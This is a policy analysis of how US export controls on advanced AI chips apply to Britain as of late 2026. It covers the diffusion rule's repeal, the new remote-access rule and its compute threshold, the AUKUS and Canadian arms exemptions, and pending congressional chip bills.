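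Chatham House put more weight on how quickly US policy changed. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. An ally can prepare for a strict rule if it knows the terms, but neither Britain nor the EU could have planned for a directive that took effect on a Friday evening and ended less than three weeks later.

Britain kept working with American developers after the directive ended, but still depended on their cooperation. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In a written answer on 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before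 release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). An MP had asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with his US counterparts proposals to let Washington halt AI development on safety grounds. Elmore replied that Britain regularly discussed AI with the United States, but did not say whether they had discussed those proposals.

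## November 2026: the formal repeal and the rules that now apply to Britain

On 19 November 2026 BIS removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, 18 months after announcing that it would. A British-owned company in Britain can now buy H100s without a licence under the regulations as written, as well as in practice. But the rule that made this change also limits how much computing power British data centres can supply to Chinese-owned customers, and lets the Commerce Secretary extend the licence requirement to more countries.

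### No general replacement

BIS had promised in May 2025 to replace the diffusion rule. Officials were then considering a system of negotiated agreements, under which Britain would have had to bargain for what Tier 1 gave it automatically. No such system took effect, and the US government never fully worked out the new regime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

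The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead changed the controls piece by piece. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the licensing policy for some chips going to China and Macau. This made no difference to British-owned buyers in Britain, who did not need licences in practice.

In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of country groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, a group of favoured partners that includes Britain. Under the 2023 controls, countries in A:5 did not need licences for AI chips. But the bureau kept the Emirates' licence requirement through an express exception, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Only approved recipients can get chips without a licence. They include Emirati government agencies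 and two AI companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval lapses after 270 days.

BIS linked this access to the agreement the two governments reached in May 2025. This arrangement is the closest example of the negotiated system officials had discussed, and it suggests how an ally might have fared under one. The Emirates got chips for named organisations, in one case for a limited time, in return for investment and other commitments. Britain is in the same country group and has no chip agreement, but any British-owned company can buy chips without approval, so Britain was probably better off without a replacement rule.

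### What the November rule removed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November and published it four days later. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips over the internet in other countries' data centres. The rule's summary mentions the repeal of the diffusion rule last, after three sets of new restrictions. The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.

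The remote access rule had been expected for some time, but it came out during a political crisis over chips reaching China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A British official who wanted to change the rule would therefore need to persuade people outside the agency that administers it.

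The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement for top-class chips. It also removed several licence exceptions and 4E091, the control on model weights. British laboratories no longer need US permission, even formally, to send their most advanced closed models to Swiss companies. The Commerce Department could still impose a requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The list of favoured countries, Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the regulations, appears to have gone too. The early 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 740* includes the United Kingdom in that list. The exception that relied on the list was still in the code in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS deleted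 both the list and the exception. This fits BIS's own description of the repeal, since the list would have no purpose without the exception.

Gayed also says that BIS removed the validated end user scheme for data centres, which was older than the diffusion rule. If BIS removed the original version as well as universal and national status, British companies lost a way to supply data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia without a licence for each shipment.

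Britain is still on other lists that favour it, groups A:1 to A:5, which are older than the diffusion rule and apply to many kinds of exports. Being in these groups does not guarantee a supply of AI chips.

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies move chips between countries while developing and making them. The other is the wider foreign direct product rule, which matters more to Britain. Under this rule, US export law still covers an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to a British-owned company in Manchester, which it did not do before 2025. The seller needs no licence to deliver the chip, but BIS can attach conditions to its use.

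### Does a chip bound for Britain need a licence?

A seller now has to consider where the chip is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it.

The November rule restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. BIS said these five countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that someone might pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Britain is not in any of the three groups or among the five named countries.

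A British university with no foreign parent can order 5,000 H100s without a licence. It does not have to sign the certification that the diffusion rule would have required, and it can buy as many as it wants. The seller still has to check the Entity List and the bans on certain military uses, as it did in 2024.

The buyer's ownership matters mainly if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that a seller needs a licence to supply these companies anywhere in the world. A British subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore in the same position as one in Malaysia. In the November rule, BIS described this requirement as existing law, so a seller could hardly argue that the repeal had ended it.

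This difficulty does not arise with owners from other countries. A Swiss-owned data centre in London can buy H100s freely, as it could in 2024. The requirement for the five added countries depends on where the chips go, so it does not apply to a Singaporean-owned data centre in London either.

British companies that want to build in the five countries are worse off than American ones. The licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller reports the shipments. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December. If Microsoft and the British company Nscale each wanted to put 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, Microsoft's supplier would have to file reports, while Nscale's would need a licence.

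Neither needed a licence for Malaysia in 2024. Under the diffusion rule, both could have applied for universal validated end user status. The November rule treats British companies like other foreign companies in this respect, and favours only US companies by nationality.

### Renting chips to Chinese customers

The new control on data centres applies everywhere, including Britain. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or owned from, Macau or a D:5 country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

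12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A British data centre can therefore supply such customers with the computing power of up to 758 H100s without a licence. It would reach the limit with fewer than 380 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about seven times the computing power that the limit allows.

The threshold is low if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the diffusion rule began to control models, would take more than ten years on 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. But BIS also wants to prevent Chinese companies from running advanced models for military and intelligence purposes, which can take far fewer chips than training them.

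BIS had a strong reason to act, because a Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in a London data centre without a US licence, though it needed one to buy them. BIS's advice on cloud services, given in 2009 and repeated in 2014, allowed this, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows that position without entirely reversing it. BIS controls the supply of chips according to who will use them, and still does not treat every use of a foreign computer as an export.

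The condition continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a British cloud company buys 2,000 H100s for British customers and later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips stay in the same racks, but US export law can treat a change in their use as a transfer. The British company would need a licence from BIS before starting the new service. BIS would judge the application case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial.

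Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. A company that supplied a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in London and 400 in Oslo could exceed the limit if it had linked the two sites. The control also covers the middle class of chips, 3A090.b, so using these less powerful chips would not avoid it.

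Building American chips into a British-made server does not avoid US controls either. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption for these servers.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt from the licence requirement. A Chinese-owned shopping or video app could rent 2,000 H100s in Britain for that purpose without a licence, but would need one to train a chatbot on the same chips. The operator would have to know what its customer was doing with the chips, which cloud companies cannot always see.

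Operators also have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A customer with a London address may have a parent in Beijing, or may resell the computing power to a company that does. Checking this will be easier for a large cloud company than for a small one. The control applies only if the operator has "knowledge", so an operator that has made careful checks is in a better position than one that has made none.

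Data centres already supplying Chinese-owned companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they could "face future export restrictions". BIS did not specify those restrictions in its summary, but losing access to new Nvidia chips would be serious for any British cloud company. Morrison Foerster found some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing arrangements contestable. A British operator that had relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 would have good reason to object to a penalty for what it did before November 2026.

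The new control affects fewer customers than the diffusion rule's certification, which would have covered Swiss and Indian customers as well as Chinese ones. But it restricts more kinds of work, since the certification applied only to training controlled models. The new control is therefore less restrictive for a British company whose foreign customers are mainly European, but more restrictive for one that rents thousands of chips to Chinese companies.

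BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres. BIS could change either, but the rule applies in the meantime.

### Britain's position at three dates

The table compares the position in late 2024, under the diffusion rule as BIS wrote it, and in December 2026.

| Case | Late 2024 | Diffusion rule | December 2026 |
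|---|---|---|---|
| British-owned company buys H100s for use in Britain | No licence | Licence required, but an exception covers most sales | No licence |
| Chinese-owned company buys H100s for use in Britain | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| US authority over an H100 sent directly from Taiwan to a British-owned buyer in Britain | No | Yes | Yes |
| British data centre rents H100s to a Chinese-owned company | No limit under the chip controls | Banned for training controlled models | Licence above about 758 H100s, except for recommender systems |
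| British-owned company installs H100s in Malaysia | No licence | Licence or company approval for large orders | Licence |

For most British buyers, only the first row matters, and their position is the same as in 2024. The other changes mainly affect cloud companies and companies that want to expand into South-East Asia or Brazil. These changes would have applied to them even if Britain had kept its Tier 1 status, because that status exempted British companies only from the diffusion rule's own requirements.

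### How Britain could lose licence-free access

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named, but must first consult either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions no role for Congress or for the country concerned.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil show how quickly a country's position can change. In 2024 their own companies could buy H100s without a licence, as British companies could, but a licence requirement took effect for them on the day BIS published the rule. Alliance with the US did not guarantee an exemption, since Thailand and Brazil are major non-NATO allies, a formal US designation that brings some military and financial privileges.

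If the Secretary added Britain, British-owned companies and universities would need licences for advanced chips. American cloud companies in Britain would probably be exempt if the terms were the same as for the five, so Google could keep filling its data centre at Waltham Cross while a British competitor waited for approval. British chip designers, whom the government's AI Hardware Plan is meant to help, could also suffer. The November rule gives designers in places that need a licence fewer ways to show a factory such as TSMC that their chips are not top-class data-centre chips.

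BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It listed possible responses:

- import restrictions
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

Lowering Britain's status could mean removing it from A:5. That alone should not create a licence requirement for AI chips, because Britain is outside the D groups and the list of five. To impose one, BIS would also have to move Britain into one of those groups or name it separately. But removal from A:5 would end the other privileges that come with it and signal that Washington no longer regarded Britain as a trusted partner.

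There is little sign that Britain is at risk of either step. The stated reason for adding a country is diversion, and American officials have not publicly accused Britain of letting chips through to China. They have instead complained about taxes, food standards and online safety. Trump threatened chip restrictions over digital taxes in August 2025, but officials would find it hard to present a tax dispute as evidence of smuggling.

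The risk would grow if many Chinese companies began using American chips through British data centres. BIS did not say in its summary what counts as tolerating evasion, so a government could not be sure how much enforcement would satisfy Washington. Under the diffusion rule, British cloud companies would have made promises to BIS about their customers. Now the British government also has a reason to know who those customers are, because its failure to act against evasion could affect every chip buyer in the country.

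## Which US export privileges for allies have lasted, and why

The Commerce Secretary could end Britain's licence-free access to AI chips without a vote in Congress. An exemption that Congress wrote into law might be harder to remove. The trade in arms and military technology offers a way to check, because the United States has exempted Britain, Australia and Canada from much of its licensing there, and only one of those exemptions rests on a statute passed for the purpose.

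### The AUKUS exemptions

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. Its main project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its members also want to develop other military technology together. In 2024 the US Commerce and State departments each stopped requiring licences for much of the trade among the three countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted first, with an interim final rule in April 2024. It covered goods on the Commerce Control List, most of which have both civilian and military uses. According to Nixon Peabody's *BIS loosens US export controls for Australia and UK* (2024), BIS removed the standard licence requirements based on national security, regional stability and missile technology for exports to the two countries. It kept the requirements for encryption products, though Akin Gump's *BIS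 Eliminates Almost All EAR Controls for Australia and the United Kingdom* notes that it asked for comments on lifting these too. According to BIS's *Commerce Significantly Streamlines Export Controls For Australia And The United Kingdom* (2024), the rule removed the need for more than 1,800 licences a year, for trade worth over $7.5 billion.

BIS could reverse this rule by publishing another one, though there is no sign that it had done so by December 2026. The rule also did not stop BIS from adding new controls. Nine months after this rule, the diffusion rule required a licence or an exception for H100s going to Britain and Australia.

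The State Department controls weapons and other military items separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In its annual defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act to provide a licensing exemption for Britain and Australia once the State Department certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The department declined to certify this in April 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS and DDTC take steps to update US export controls*. It did so on 15 August, and Britain published a matching exemption from its own licensing the next day, according to Sidley's *US State Department Publishes DDTC Rule* (2024). The American exemption took effect on 1 September.

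A company can use it if the trade meets four main conditions:

- The goods or services stay within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is a registered US company, a national government department, or a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted as an "Authorized User".
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress, and the deal does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

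A British company that later wants to send the item to France, for example, still needs authorisation from the State Department.

In its final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the U.S. Department of State estimated that the Excluded Technology List would exclude about 18% of the licence requests it had received for the two countries over three months. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The list covers many missile items and some classified space technology. It also has an entry in the category for submersible vessels, which one commenter said would disrupt AUKUS itself. The department kept the entry to continue reviewing transfers of that technology.

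The Trump administration published this final rule on 30 December 2025, by which time more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users. The rule widened the exemption so that British government departments no longer had to appear on the list of Authorized Users. A second exemption covered equipment that supports the three countries' armed forces on operations. The administration said the rule was part of Trump's drive to speed up arms sales and would reduce paperwork for exporters.

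The State Department can narrow the exemption without a vote in Congress. It can add items to the excluded list by publishing a notice, and it does not have to consult the public first, because the law treats arms exports as a matter of foreign affairs. Abolishing the exemption would be harder. The department reads the Act as calling for an exemption once the department had certified Britain and Australia, so it would need either grounds for reversing that certification or a change in the law. The Act also limits the department's power to extend the exemption. When commenters asked it to add Canada, it replied that Congress had not included Canada.

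### Canada's exemption, cut in 1999 and restored in 2001

Canada's own exemption dates from 1954, and for decades no other country had one. The State Department says it is based on a different part of the Arms Export Control Act from the AUKUS exemption.

The U.S. Department of State's *Amendments to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1999) removed all firearms and their ammunition from the exemption, along with some missile, stealth and satellite technology. The change took effect on publication, on 12 April 1999. Companies that had relied on the exemption for continuing work had 30 days to apply for a licence or stop. As with the AUKUS rule, the department did not have to consult the public.

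It gave two main reasons. Clinton had agreed with other leaders in the Americas to tighten controls on firearms, and the department had evidence that companies were misusing the exemption. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) describes 19 criminal investigations and seizures. Three involved actual diversions, to China, Iran and Pakistan, and the rest were attempted diversions or technical violations. In one case, a large American defence company sent communications equipment to its Canadian plant under the exemption and then on to Pakistan without permission. In another, investigators accused an Iranian intelligence group of setting up a company in Canada to obtain parts for Hawk missiles. Another 23 exporters had admitted misusing the exemption.

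The State Department wrote that it was making the changes "in consultation with" Canada, while the Government of Canada's *Key events that shaped the Controlled Goods Program* says that Washington "unilaterally revoked" the exemption. Officials may have talked without Canada agreeing, which would fit both accounts, but "revoked" is too strong because many items could still cross the border without a licence. Even so, Canadian companies struggled with the loss of American technology and customers, according to FlightGlobal's *US export changes hit Canada*.

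The governments reached an agreement in principle in October 1999, within six months. Implementing it took much longer because Canada had to change its laws. Canada matched its export control list to the American one, and in October 2000 its parliament gave a minister the power to decide who could handle military goods inside the country. A registration scheme for companies followed in April 2001. Canada also agreed that American items could not be exported or transferred within the country without US approval.

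The exemption came back on 30 May 2001, just over two years after the cut. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Exports to Canada*, the department had published the new rule that February. This gave exporters three months to prepare for the restoration, though they had been given no time to prepare for the cut.

The restored version added temporary imports and more services but still left out missile technology. The 1999 rule had allowed access only to Canadian citizens and, by Canada's account, excluded those who were also nationals of certain countries, such as Iran. Workers who lost access brought human rights complaints against their employers, and the governments did not settle the dispute until August 2011. The text on FindLaw shows that the exemption was still in the regulations in June 2026.

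GAO studied the Canadian case partly because the State Department had started negotiating similar exemptions with Britain and Australia in 2000. It advised the department to agree in advance on what to control and who could have access, then to check how the arrangement worked. Britain did not receive such an exemption until 2024, apart from a separate one under a defence trade treaty.

### Congress and the chip bills

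Congress has never given allies a comparable exemption for AI chips, but it came fairly close in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, whose main purpose was to put American buyers first. The act appeared in an early Senate draft of the annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* interpreted that draft as putting American buyers ahead of all foreign customers, including allies.

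A later version was more favourable to allies. The amendment in the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), which the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed with Elizabeth Warren in September 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. Britain is in the first two. The priority for American buyers would have applied only to sales to arms-embargoed countries and to countries that host, or intend to host, those countries' military or intelligence facilities. Before such a sale, a chip company would have had to offer the same chips to American buyers on the same terms for at least 15 business days, and to certify that no American orders were waiting and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better deal.

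The amendment would therefore have protected Britain's licence-free access in statute, but only weakly. BIS maintains the country groups, so it could have ended the exemption by removing Britain from both A:4 and A:5. British buyers would then have needed licences automatically, unlike under the rule of November 2026. The exemption also applied only to the amendment's own licence requirement, and BIS could have imposed another under its existing powers.

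In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a supporter's account, describes the Senate version as giving US buyers priority over sales to "countries of concern". But the House version of the defence bill had no such measure, and Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported in December that lawmakers had left it out of the final text. Nvidia and the White House had both opposed it.

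A year later, three other bills were close to becoming law by the same route. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Congress was moving to put them into the next defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and let Congress block licences for other advanced chips.
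- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking or checking on advanced chips after they leave the United States.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines, and give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

None of the three, as reported, would guarantee an ally its chips. None would put American buyers ahead of British ones either.

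The Chip Security Act would affect Britain most directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. A clause quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to covered chips sent to any "foreign country" and makes no exception for allies. A British company with H100s in Manchester might have to accept either software that reports the chips' location or regular inspections, and the Commerce Department would decide which. Supporters have argued that this could help allies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better tracking might allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners, but that sentence was in the bill's opening statements of purpose and would not have required any shipments.

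British data centres may get chip-tracking software whatever Congress does. Faisal reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt a program that can track the chips for US government audits. Nscale would presumably be one of those companies.

Congress can use a statute to pressure allies as well as to protect them. The MATCH Act, for example, is aimed at China but would mainly affect companies in two allied countries, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Both countries were in Tier 1.

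On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last the bills needed from congressional leaders. The final text had not yet come out, and both chambers still had to pass it.

### Has statute made a difference?

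If legal form determined how long a privilege lasted, the AUKUS arms exemption should have been the most secure of these arrangements and the two BIS rules the least secure.

| Privilege | Legal form | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's arms exemption | State Department regulation under a general power | Began in 1954, cut in 1999, mostly restored in 2001, still in force |
| AUKUS exemption for arms | State Department regulation under a specific statute | Began in September 2024, widened in December 2025, still in force |
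| AUKUS exemption for Commerce-controlled goods | BIS interim final rule | Began in April 2024, apparently still in force |
| Tier 1 status | BIS interim final rule | Began in January 2025, unenforced from May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 |

The record fits that prediction only partly. The two BIS rules are the most telling comparison, because the agency issued them under the same president, nine months apart and in the same legal form. Trump's officials abandoned the 2025 rule within four months of taking office but seem to have left the April 2024 rule alone. The most likely explanation is the rules' content. The 2024 rule saved American exporters work and imposed no requirements on anyone else, so nobody had much reason to attack it. The 2025 rule restricted American sales to most of the world, and Britain's Tier 1 privilege ended when officials abandoned the whole rule.

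Canada's exemption also lasted 45 years before the State Department cut it back in 1999, though no statute singled out Canada as the AUKUS law singles out Britain and Australia. Most regulations do not last that long, with or without a statute behind them.

A statute may still help protect an export privilege. The AUKUS arms exemption is untested, because no administration is known to have tried to end it. A statute would matter most if a president wanted to withdraw a privilege and officials could not do so without Congress. Tier 1 might have survived on paper if Congress had enacted it, although BIS declined to enforce a binding regulation for 18 months.

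Four cases are too few to settle the question. Two of the three survivors are less than three years old, and both have spent most of that time under a single administration. The cases are also not independent, because American officials had Canada's troubles in mind when they first negotiated with Britain and Australia. Arms differ from AI chips, which private companies buy in much larger numbers and for mostly civilian purposes. Privileges that the United States considered but never granted, or quietly let lapse, are also easy to miss.

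### Mutual dependence

Another view is that Washington will not cut off allies it needs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a version of this argument in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which warned that Tier 2 countries would not accept depending on "Washington's goodwill" indefinitely. They might build a less advanced but adequate alternative together, or turn to open models, including Chinese ones. The United States would then gradually lose customers and influence without an open break.

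The rule's withdrawal fits this argument, since BIS wanted to repair relations with those countries. But Britain had been treated well and was less likely to look for other suppliers, so it had less leverage over Washington.

Mutual dependence did not fully protect Canada's exemption. Few countries depend on each other more than Canada and the United States. GAO noted that they were each other's largest trading partners and shared the defence of North America, with a defence industry that worked across the border. The State Department still cut back the exemption overnight. Dependence may explain why it left much of the exemption in place and why talks produced an agreement within six months. But Canadian companies still faced two years of extra licensing, and Canada, not the United States, had to rewrite its laws.

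CSIS also suggested that Washington had favoured countries whose export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. This fits the arms cases well, since Canada regained its exemption by copying American controls and Britain got one only after the State Department judged its system comparable. Matching controls remove one reason for officials to object, but they do not protect an ally from decisions made for other reasons. Britain lost Tier 1 status in May 2025 even though its export controls were presumably as good as they had been in January.

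### Commercial interest

American companies want to sell to allies, and the Trump administration wants them to. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged senators to drop the bill because he wanted American firms to sell more chips abroad, especially to allies. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* opposed the bill too, arguing that it would also restrict older chips that posed no threat to national security.

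Commercial interest probably does more than statute to protect Britain's access to US chips. It helped to end the diffusion rule and defeat the GAIN AI Act, and it was one of the State Department's reasons for widening the AUKUS exemption. But sellers have no special interest in British customers. The amended GAIN AI Act already exempted Britain, so Nvidia was mainly defending its sales to China when it fought the bill.

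Politics can also override American companies' interest in keeping an export privilege. In 1999 American defence companies had strong reasons to keep their easy access to Canada, but some had broken the rules, and their own admissions helped to justify cutting that access. Nvidia's influence had weakened by December 2026, after the scandal over chips reaching China. At a Senate hearing that month, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting Banks's earlier bill and now said it supported the bill.

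### Executive discretion

None of this may matter much if officials can change their minds overnight. In July 2026, Chatham House described a US shift towards "ad hoc government control" of AI. It cited the directive that cut off Anthropic's models in June, and it noted that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The government can make such a request without a regulation, and an exemption from licensing would not protect a British customer against it.

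The arms cases support part of this argument. The State Department cut Canada's exemption in a day, and its refusal in April 2024 to certify Britain delayed an exemption Congress had already approved. Even the AUKUS statute lets officials control the excluded list and influence who may use the exemption.

But Washington's discretion to withdraw a privilege doesn't explain when it will do so. In the same month, the same administration suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal and widened the AUKUS exemption, though it didn't have to do either. It treated arms as a business it wanted to speed up and the technology deal as something it could withhold in a trade dispute.

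The reason Washington cuts an ally's access also affects what the ally can do about it. Canada lost access because American goods were being diverted through its territory, so it could regain it by stopping the diversion. If Washington restricted chip exports over a British tax or food standard, tighter British export controls would not help, and ministers would have to decide whether the chips were worth changing the tax or standard.
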